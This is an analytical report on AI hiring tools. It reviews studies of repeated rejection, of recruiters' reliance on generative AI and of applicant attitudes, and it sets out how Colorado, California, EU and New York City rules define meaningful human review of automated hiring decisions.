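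Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so large gaps cancelling out in opposite directions can explain little of the reassuring average. The average probably looked reassuring because positions with small gaps outnumbered those with large ones.

The number of affected positions may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. But adverse impact doesn't prove that the models were wrong about who would do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the games predicted job performance. They treat the gaps as grounds for investigation, which is also how US law uses the threshold. The findings may not apply to tools that read CVs, because the models in the study were trained on game results.

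### The same people rejected repeatedly

If several employers use the same company's tool, they may all reject a person it scores low. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the models for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

The researchers compared these rates with those expected if each position's decision were independent of the others. As a rough estimate, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, someone who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them with probability 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers' baseline instead uses the actual rejection rate at each position, and the observed rates of systemic rejection were well above it.

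Pymetrics' methods made repeated rejection more likely. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the company reused a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application that person made for most of a year. In the data, 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected at one company would get the same score at another that used the same model. Few people applied to two companies that shared a model, however.

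Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional repeated rejections in the Pymetrics data may be a feature of relying on one supplier.

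But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally attractive to employers, and real applicants differ in ability. Employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates even if they had never shared a tool. For example, if half of applicants had a 20% chance of rejection each time and the other half had a 64% chance, the average rejection rate would still be 42%. If every employer decided separately, about 8.5% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, which is close to the observed 10%. The study shows that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how many of them separate tools or human recruiters would have rejected.

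Repeated rejection also affected only a small share of applicants in the data. About 84% applied to only one Pymetrics position. The 10% who got no recommendation from four applications were about 3,600 people, and the 4% who got none from ten were about 21. The researchers counted positions, some of which may have been at the same employer. But the data cover only one supplier over four years, and applicants would be more likely to encounter the same tool repeatedly if a few suppliers came to dominate.

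To see whether people could avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely, the researchers ran the stored game results of 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, though a recommendation only moves an application on to a human recruiter. The researchers then limited each person to models for positions that similar applicants had applied for, and drew from those at random. A person would have needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

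### What reviewers at one employer could have caught

The data end with the models' recommendations, so they do not show what reviewers did next. Some employers saw graded recommendations, such as three colours or five bands, and may have looked again at borderline cases. Bommasani and colleagues assume that most people without a recommendation went no further, because each position received about 2,400 applications. This is reasonable but untested. They note that where there are fewer applicants, people in the bottom half of a ranking still reach the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

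An employer could have found the racial gaps without data from other companies if it had recorded applicants' race, calculated the rates separately for each position, and had enough applicants for a reliable result. Reviewers reading individual applications would have been much less likely to notice the gaps, since even at a ratio of 0.75 they could still have seen many recommended Black candidates.

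Reviewers could also have sampled the applications that the model did not recommend, about 1,000 for an average position. The CVs would have shown them things that the games did not, such as whether an applicant had already done the job.

Employers had influence earlier, when they selected which current employees Pymetrics would use to train the model. Bommasani and colleagues describe this as the employers' main influence over the model. A manager who checked whether those 50 or more employees were good at the job, and not just typical of past hiring, might have prevented errors that reviewers would later struggle to see.

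No single employer could have seen the repeated rejections. When a model rejects two in five applicants, one more rejection looks ordinary, and the employer does not know that three others have rejected the same person. According to Dunham, Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, alleges that companies using its tools passed him over for more than 100 positions. Whether or not the software was responsible, each company would have seen only its own decision.

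One employer's review can still help such a person a little. Suppose four employers' models all reject an applicant, and a reviewer of rejected applications has a 10% chance of putting this one through. If only one employer has such a reviewer, the applicant has a 10% chance of reaching the next step somewhere. If all four do, and the reviewers judge independently, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Measuring how often the same people are rejected everywhere would require records from many employers, which in practice means the supplier's data.

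### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Some employers gave managers automated hiring recommendations long before they had language models. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm based on earlier employees' results rated them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The companies encouraged HR managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked.

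The main measure of success was how long employees stayed. This mattered to the companies because the median employee left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare employees hired with and without it. They estimate that employees stayed about 25% longer when managers hired with the test.

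Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers overruled the test. They counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Because some managers had few green applicants to choose from, the researchers divided each manager's exceptions by the maximum number that manager could have made.

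Suppose three green and two yellow people apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant ahead of the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. The maximum is six, which would result from hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

Among 445 managers, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. A rate of overruling the test one standard deviation higher was associated with stays 6% to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location. If managers had overruled the test mainly because they knew something useful about an applicant, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

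Managers sometimes passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, then hired the green applicant in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. These green employees stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones chosen ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The evidence is clearer for cases where managers chose a red applicant first. Green applicants hired later stayed 14% longer than the red ones chosen ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer.

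Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of those hired, at six of the companies. In these data, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, so they do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

The main weakness is that the records show who was hired but not who received an offer. If a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, that hire wrongly appears as an exception. This could bias the result, since employees may also leave quickly in places where good applicants refuse offers. The pattern held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

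The study also did not compare managers with the test alone. Every manager used judgement, including when choosing among green applicants, where it may have been valuable. Managers who overruled the test more often did worse, which suggests that many of their overrides introduced mistakes instead of correcting them. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's knowledge may be worth more in complex jobs, or where the manager will work with the person hired.

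### Why a more balanced list can contain worse predictions

The Jobindex and service-job results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Kaya and Bogers measured the mix of men and women among people contacted, but did not know how well anyone would have done the job. Hoffman and colleagues looked at how long employees stayed and did not examine whether managers' exceptions favoured one group.

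Suppose a tool chooses 20 people from 100 women and 100 men. It picks 8 women and 12 men, a ratio of 0.67. In each group, 80% of the people it picks are suitable, for a total of 16. A reviewer then replaces two of the men with two women, which raises the ratio to 1.

If the reviewer chooses which women to add on a general impression and only half of them are suitable, the expected number of suitable people falls from 16 to 15.4. If the tool has been underrating women and 90% of those the reviewer adds are suitable, the number rises to 16.2. The ratio of women to men is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Jobindex's reply rates suggest that gender balance did not reduce suitability much, but only records of later performance could confirm whether it did.

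Reviewers do not always make a list more balanced. In Cowgill's trial, screeners who overruled the algorithm would probably have made the choices less balanced and less accurate. The effect on balance depends on whether the tool or the reviewers are more biased, and an employer has to measure that for its own jobs.

The Pymetrics study shows a complication that the other two could not, which is that a tool used by many employers is likely to misjudge an applicant in the same way at all of them. Inconsistent judgement among recruiters makes each employer's predictions worse, but it also gives an applicant rejected by one recruiter a fresh chance with the next. A shared tool removes that inconsistency, which gets more of the right people interviews if the tool is accurate but makes a fresh chance less likely for anyone it wrongly rejects.

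## What recruiters and applicants say and do

Hiring records show whom recruiters chose, but not how much they relied on AI to choose. Interviews with recruiters provide some evidence of this reliance. They suggest that recruiters can make every final decision and still have little control over the information they base it on.

### Where recruiters feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring. Between them, they used it at every step before the job offer. They used it to turn conversations with hiring managers into job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to write database searches, filter applications and summarise interviews.

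The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their decisions, and many described AI's part as low-level work. Surati and colleagues argue that this work influenced decisions more than the recruiters recognised and call AI an "invisible architect" of hiring.

A director of recruitment, for instance, said his team made no real hiring decisions with AI. But the team used AI to write scoring guides, and once used a guide without checking it. The guide's seventh item did not belong there, and the interviewers hadn't asked candidates about it. It still distorted the team's rankings, so the team made its decisions partly by a standard that nobody on it had chosen.

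Another recruiter gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, a hiring manager who reads only the summary can't consider that answer.

Some recruiters also left screening to AI. One trusted her filter, so she saw no need to double-check it. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates that an AI agent approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and believed the agent did only what she told it to. Setting the criteria does give a recruiter a lot of influence over who passes, but to know that the agent was following her instructions, she would have had to check some of its decisions, including rejections.

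Several recruiters had little choice about using AI because their employers had made it a goal or a requirement. Some also worried about losing skills. One junior recruiter was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". A recruiter who doesn't understand the questions has little basis for overriding the AI's assessment of an answer.

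These accounts show what recruiters delegate, but not whether their decisions got worse, because Surati and colleagues did not watch the recruiters work or compare their choices with and without AI. The researchers approached 560 people to find most of their participants, so the sample may not be typical. Their conclusion that AI saved little time overall and led to worse hires has weak support. One participant said AI saved 60% of the day, and the claim about worse hires is based largely on one recruiter's account of high staff turnover.

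### What changed between 2020 and 2025

Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals between June and September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Eight discussed sourcing software and seven discussed AI-scored tests or video interviews. These were separate products whose output was usually a ranked list or a score, so recruiters could see what the AI had suggested and decide how far to follow it.

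One technical recruiter worried that the algorithms would miss people with transferable skills, so she wrote her own searches and often reordered the results. Another stopped using a sourcing tool because he could do the same work by hand. A third liked such tools enough to pay for one personally, but after the recruiter approved several profiles of Google employees, the tool suggested only other Google employees. This resembles the earlier invented example, in which a recruiter's preferences narrowed later slates.

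By 2025, 14 of the 22 people in the newer study discussed using ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, and much of recruiters' AI use was for drafting and summarising. A recruiter can ignore a ranked list and search by hand, but a scoring guide is harder to set aside because it defines what a good candidate is.

However, some rejections already went unreviewed in 2020, when an HR analyst told Li and colleagues that people rarely looked at candidates in the bottom tiers of a game-based test. The main change seems to be that AI now also helps write the criteria and prepare the evidence. Both samples are small, and the earlier interviews focused on particular products, which may explain part of the difference.

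### Polls on rejection without human review

Several companies have polled employers about how often AI rejects applicants without human review. The most widely quoted figure, 21%, comes from Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in the Hiring Process*. Later figures come from Resume.org's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025), MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* and Resume Genius' *Hiring Insights Report*.

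| Sponsor and date | Respondents | What the question covered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder, October 2024 | 948 business leaders | Automatic rejection without human review | 21% at all stages, 50% only at résumé screening, 29% never |
| Resume.org, August 2025 | 1,399 US managers | Rejection based on AI recommendations | 35% at any stage, 39% only at early stages, 26% always with human oversight |
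| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | 1,000 US HR employees | Automatic rejection before a person sees the applicant | 65% yes |
| Resume Genius, 2026 | Hiring managers | What AI may do in their hiring | 6% let it advance or reject people with limited human review |

These figures do not show a trend, because the questions and the respondents differ. Resume Builder's three answers add up to 100%, but only about half of the companies in its poll used AI in hiring. The 21% is probably a share of those that did, or about 11% of all the companies polled. A second résumé site has published figures from what appears to be the same August 2025 poll, so they are probably not separate confirmation.

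The two 2026 results, 65% and 6%, may reflect similar practices that respondents described differently. In the Resume Genius survey, another 19% said AI screens out some candidates using rules that people set. If an employer's software removes everyone without a work permit, one manager might call that automatic rejection and another might call it a rule set by people.

All four sponsors sell or promote help with CVs, so worry about AI filters is good for their business. Their respondents may also use more AI than most employers do. In the MyPerfectResume poll, 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions, compared with SHRM's figure of 27% for any use of AI in recruiting. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) also found only modest use of AI among New Jersey employers, most often for sourcing.

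Even when employers truthfully say that a person reviews every rejection, readers learn little about the quality of the review. Suppose two employers give this answer. Each receives 400 applications, and a tool recommends rejecting 380. At the first, a recruiter reads each of the 380 CVs for a minute, more than six hours in total, and overrides 12 of the rejections. At the second, a recruiter scrolls through the list for two minutes and confirms it.

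To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many CVs the recruiter opened, how long each stayed open, and how many recommendations the recruiter overrode. Hiring software can often record at least some of this, as Jobindex's does.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many described their tools as decision support, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. The sample is too small to give a national rate, but it shows that employers can mistakenly believe a person is making the decisions.

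### More applications with less information in each

*Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed 109 million applications made through Ashby, a hiring platform. Applications per hire rose from 121 in the first quarter of 2021 to a peak of 319 at the end of 2024, then fell to 291 in the first quarter of 2026. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to 4.7% for business jobs and 3.6% for technical ones.

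The average recruiter on Ashby made 7.3 hires in the first quarter of 2026 and so handled about 2,100 applications. Reading each for a minute would take 35 hours, or about one of the quarter's 13 working weeks. On average, then, these employers could still have someone look briefly at every CV. But applications arrive unevenly. The chief executive of Greenhouse told Fortune (2026) that recruiters often receive hundreds or thousands within days, and they are most likely to rely on a filter at those times.

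It is unclear how much of the increase comes from AI. For about $20, applicants can buy tools that apply for jobs automatically, but Perry's evidence linking the rise to AI is anecdotal. Employers have also been hiring less, which raises the number of applications per hire even if people apply as often as before. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, based on another platform's records, puts hiring 30% below its 2021 level. It also reports that recruiting teams are 14% smaller than in 2021 and that each recruiter handles 93% more applications.

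Application volume may have stopped rising. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which covers 161.8 million US applications, finds that volume stayed flat between January and August 2026, while applications per hire fell from 249 to 199.

AI-written applications also make each CV less informative. Some of the recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study distrusted CVs that matched the job description too closely, and one treated words in bold as a warning sign. These signs are a poor test of whether an applicant is genuine, because three in four US job seekers use AI to polish their applications, according to Fortune (2025). In the Greenhouse poll covered by Human Resources Director, 34% of recruiters and hiring managers said they often screened out real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated. In such cases the human reviewer makes the mistake, and a tool that ignored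 writing style might avoid it.

Employers have responded partly by adding another human interview, as 57% of recruiters in the same poll had done. Some recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they now relied more on gut instinct and on fit with the company's culture. An additional interview can provide information that a CV no longer does. Gut instinct is less promising, because overall impressions have predicted job performance poorly in research on personnel selection.

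### Whether applicants want a person to decide

The best survey evidence on applicants' attitudes is a few years old. Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023) describes a poll of about 11,000 US adults by the Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell hiring products. More than 70% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make them.

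More recent polls had similar results but asked different questions. In July 2026, YouGov polled 4,926 adults in Great Britain about job interviews. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reports that support for face-to-face interviews ranged from 60% in London to 73% in Scotland. Tilo (2026), in *'Not a chatbot'*, reports that 70% of more than 3,000 workers polled by Staffmark, a staffing company, wanted people to lead the stage between application and interview. Staffmark has an interest in that answer, and people may want human contact without minding whether software scores their CV. The ICO's research found that the public could see the value of CV filtering but was warier of online behavioural assessments.

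Applicants' responses to AI interviews depend on the job and the alternatives. Greenhouse data in Axios (2026) suggest that 38% of US applicants have abandoned a hiring process over an AI interview. But in the call-centre trial, few applicants refused the AI interview, and most of those who made a choice preferred it.

### An experiment on who applies

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) tested how the choice of evaluator affects who applies. Each of the 1,191 UK participants wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and performance in a maths task. They then chose either to take £4 for certain or to apply for a £16 prize, which went to the highest-scoring of four applications. A participant with an average chance of winning, one in four, could therefore expect £4 either way.

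Each participant made this choice four times, knowing each time whether a person or GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would decide the scores.

| Who decided the score | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A person who had seen the AI's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| The AI, after seeing a person's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| The AI alone | 30.0% | 28.8% |

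With the AI alone, applications fell by about three percentage points among men (p = 0.048) and four to five among women (p = 0.01). When a person made the decision with the AI's advice, which is closest to how most employers say they use AI, the falls were too small to rule out chance. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that human involvement reduces the deterrent effect but does not remove it, though this conclusion is better supported where the AI had the final say.

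The effect came mainly from participants who disliked competition. Before the hiring task, participants had chosen between a fixed payment for each correct maths answer and a contest that only the best performer would win. When the AI decided alone, the application rate among women who had avoided the contest fell from 23.4% to 19.2%, and the rate among men who had avoided it fell slightly more, from 20.3% to 15.8%. When a person decided with AI advice, the women's rate fell by about three points, though not conclusively (p = 0.087), and the men's barely changed. Irlenbusch and colleagues emphasise that AI particularly discouraged these women, but they differed from the men mainly when a person made the decision with AI advice.

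Some people who didn't apply would have done well. Women who avoided the contest expected an average score of 5.9 out of 10 from the AI and received 6.2. Men who chose the contest expected 6.8 and received 4.7, but they applied at about the same rate whether a person or the AI decided. An employer that announced AI evaluation could therefore lose good candidates before they submitted anything to review.

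The result conflicts with the web developer experiment by Avery and colleagues, in which mentioning AI narrowed the gap between men and women in completing applications. That experiment involved a real job in an industry where women may expect bias from human assessors, whereas Irlenbusch and colleagues offered a small prize for a maths-related task. They also varied whether evaluators would see participants' gender. This had no significant effect on who applied, which suggests that fear of gender bias had little influence on their participants' choices.

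## What the law accepts as human review

Employers often say that a person makes every hiring decision, and lawmakers have begun to specify what that person has to do. The legal effect of an adequate review varies. In California, it can exempt a tool from the rules entirely. Colorado presumes that the tool influenced the decision, so the employer needs the review as evidence that it didn't. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of recruitment tools even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

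### Colorado's presumption about scores

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs. Under the definition in the bill as introduced, the tool's output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or limiting the options.

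A regulator can rarely prove what influenced a recruiter, so the attorney general's rules put the burden of proof on the employer. The rules presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation a tool gives a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision (version adopted on 19 November 2026, quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

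The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. This includes evidence that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, and that they had enough time, authority and knowledge of the subject to do so.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. If the manager had simply hired whoever the tool ranked first, the employer would have no such evidence.

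The list of evidence also includes a decision that went against the AI's output, although an override alone does not show that a review was careful. The rule gives employers a reason to want some overrides on file. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with good tools already overrode too many correct recommendations.

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), one standard considered in an earlier draft would have let an employer rebut the presumption with an independent judgement that the decision maker had recorded before seeing the AI's output. The state chose another standard, but a recruiter's own scores, time-stamped before the AI's, should still help an employer show that the review was independent.

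The law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* calls this a helpful exception for employers. But AI drafting can distort decisions, as it did for one recruiting team in Surati and colleagues' interviews. A drafted guide or summary also contains no score that would trigger the presumption.

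### The review a rejected applicant can request

When a covered tool has influenced a rejection, the employer must tell the applicant within 30 days what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for a person to review the decision. According to Staney, the employer has 10 days to confirm that it has received the request and 45 days to finish the review. Staney adds that AI may not assist with the review.

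Under the bill as introduced, this reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, such as the CV, and must not default to the tool's output. They must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations and the main factors behind its output.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department later revised, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The employer must also record who reviewed the case, when, with what evidence and why.

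In that draft, the reviewer first decides what kind of review could change the outcome. In one example, a shop refuses someone a credit card because of a low credit score, and the reviewer checks only that the tool worked properly before confirming the refusal. If the payroll tool rejected an applicant for lacking an accounting degree, a reviewer might similarly check only that it had applied the requirement correctly, not whether the job needs a degree. An applicant who explained that they had run a hospital payroll for ten years would have a better chance of getting a full review.

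Employers need only offer the review to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, the harm to the applicant was weighed against the cost of the review, the employer's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. A review was presumed reasonable when someone had suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The draft's examples of this were about housing, so an applicant who was denied an interview may have a weaker claim.

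Reviews could take considerable time. In another example in the draft, an employer uses AI to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If a quarter of the other 77 asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the reviewer would need more than nine hours. For the payroll job, with 390 of 400 applicants rejected, the same assumptions give about 49 hours, compared with the two hours the recruiter had for the original screening.

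The review can also be too slow. An employer that uses all the time it has could answer the applicant 75 days after the rejection, while the whole hiring process in the call-centre trial took about three weeks. Under the August draft, employers were to suspend the rejection during the review where possible, but a hospital that needs somebody to run its payroll may not be able to wait.

This review still has one advantage over a routine check of every recommendation, because applicants choose whether to ask for it and those with a good case are more likely to ask. Suppose a tool is wrong for 15% of all applicants but about 40% of those who ask. To improve accuracy, a reviewer of all the recommendations would have to be 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one (0.85/0.15). A reviewer of only the requested cases would have to be 1.5 times as likely (0.6/0.4). The 40% is an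 assumption, and it would be too high if most suitable applicants never asked.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the law in January

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order has put enforcement on hold. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court barred the state from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protects companies from investigation and penalties for alleged violations up to that date.

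Under the timetable quoted by the law firm Proskauer, xAI has 28 days to file its request after the final adoption of rules for the 2024 law or any law that replaces it. If the 28 days began on 19 November, they end on 17 December. Staney notes that the rules are adopted but not yet final, so the deadline may be later. Either way, the hold will probably last into 2027.

The order's protection is less clear for an employer that breaks the new law, because the order was about the old one. The state had told the court that it did not intend to enforce the 2024 law or a replacement until it had finished making the rules, and those are now nearly finished. The National Law Review adds that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot, since it drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the lawsuit. An employer that ignores the January date is relying on the court to read its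 order broadly.

Even without the order, applicants could not sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Employers get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

### California's test and one glance at a score

California's rules also start on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with whatever else is relevant to the case, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

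Suppose the payroll tool gives an applicant 41 out of 100, and the recruiter rejects them. The table shows how the two states would probably treat different kinds of review.

| What the recruiter did | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Glanced at the score and rejected the applicant | No human involvement, so the rules cover the tool | The presumption applies, and the employer has nothing to rebut it with |
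| Looked at the CV for 18 seconds and followed the score | Depends on whether this counts as review and analysis | The presumption applies, and the employer must show that 18 seconds was enough |
| Understood the score, studied the CV, phoned the applicant and kept notes | Human involvement, so the tool falls outside the rules | The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it |
| Did the same but kept no notes | Outside the rules, if the employer can show what happened | The presumption probably stands |
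| Never looked, because the applicant was below the cut-off | No human involvement | Probably covered, since the ranking decided whom the recruiter could choose |

If a recruiter only glances at the score, the tool falls under both California's and Colorado's rules. The states differ most over careful review, which counts in Colorado only if the employer can prove it. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Colorado that its threshold was much lower than California's. It asked the state to presume that the law does not apply to general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

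Colorado's law also covers more organisations than California's rules. California's apply only to businesses above certain limits, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no such limits and covers non-profits.

California's rules don't require a human reviewer for every hiring tool they cover. Normally the business must either let people opt out of the technology or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if the employer uses it only to assess people's ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer could then let the tool reject applicants without human review, provided that it gave them the required notice and access to information.

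This exception depends on how well the tool works, not on a description of the reviewer, so it is closer to what research on accuracy measures. It could also be hard to meet. A tool like the one at Jobindex, which was trained on whether candidates replied to a recruiter, would not obviously qualify as a test of ability to do the job.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act and the GDPR

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies AI for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. It makes an exception for tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence decisions, but never for tools that profile people. Predicting from a CV how well someone suits a job is profiling, so an employer that uses such a tool has to meet the Act's duties even if a recruiter carefully reviews the predictions.

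Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, employers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify how long a recruiter should spend on a CV, and it has no equivalent of Colorado's list of evidence. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

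The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The law allows such decisions in some cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

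Having a recruiter click "confirm" is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, according to guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. California's test is similar.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to do business with someone. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores the payroll applicants could be making the decision, even though the hospital's recruiter formally rejects them. But the case did not settle how heavily an employer would have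 to rely on a score for this reasoning to apply.

### New York City's audits and Mobley v. Workday

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check a covered hiring tool every year and to publish the resulting selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit does not test the human reviewer. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that calls the score one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit.

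Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest broke the law, because they cannot tell which of them used a covered tool. An audit can also combine data from several employers, and the Pymetrics records show that an average can hide large gaps at individual positions.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether a software supplier can be liable under ordinary discrimination law. Mobley, the applicant with more than 100 rejections, blames Workday's tools for them. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, the court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting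 others. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that nobody had read the application.

In May 2025, the court allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over across the US. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and Mobley was still pursuing the case in 2026. If he wins, suppliers will find it harder to avoid liability by pointing out that their customers made the final decision.

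### People a sourcing agent never showed to anyone

Most of these laws are written as though the employer has rejected somebody it can name, so they fit applicants much better than people whose profiles a sourcing agent searched and passed over.

Colorado's law covers job applicants who live in the state, so it could leave out people who never hear about a job, either because they have not applied or because they live elsewhere. The bill as introduced also covered anyone a Colorado business considered for an opportunity in the state, but according to Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, the final law excludes nonresident applicants. A resident who has not applied might still count as a consumer under the bill's broader definition.

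The other obstacle is that the bill excluded "search" from the decisions it covers, and Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* lists the same exclusion in its summary of the final law. The word appears beside advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, so lawmakers may have been thinking of ordinary search engines. A sourcing agent also scores and recommends people, which the law treats as forms of influence. Until a court or the attorney general settles the question, an employer could argue either that the exclusion covers sourcing agents or that it does not.

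The August proposal would have partly closed this gap. Fisher Phillips reports that the proposal's presumption also covered output used to screen the information the decision maker sees. The presumption Staney quotes from the adopted rules depends on the employer reviewing the output, so a score that the agent uses to drop a profile before the recruiter sees the slate would not obviously trigger it. The state could still try to prove that the tool influenced the outcome.

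Nobody reviews the people a search leaves out, so their cases have no human involvement under California's test. But the rules apply to providing or denying an opportunity, and it is unclear whether failing to find someone amounts to denying them a job. California also requires notice by the time the business collects the information, which is hard to apply when an employer searches profiles that another company collected years earlier.

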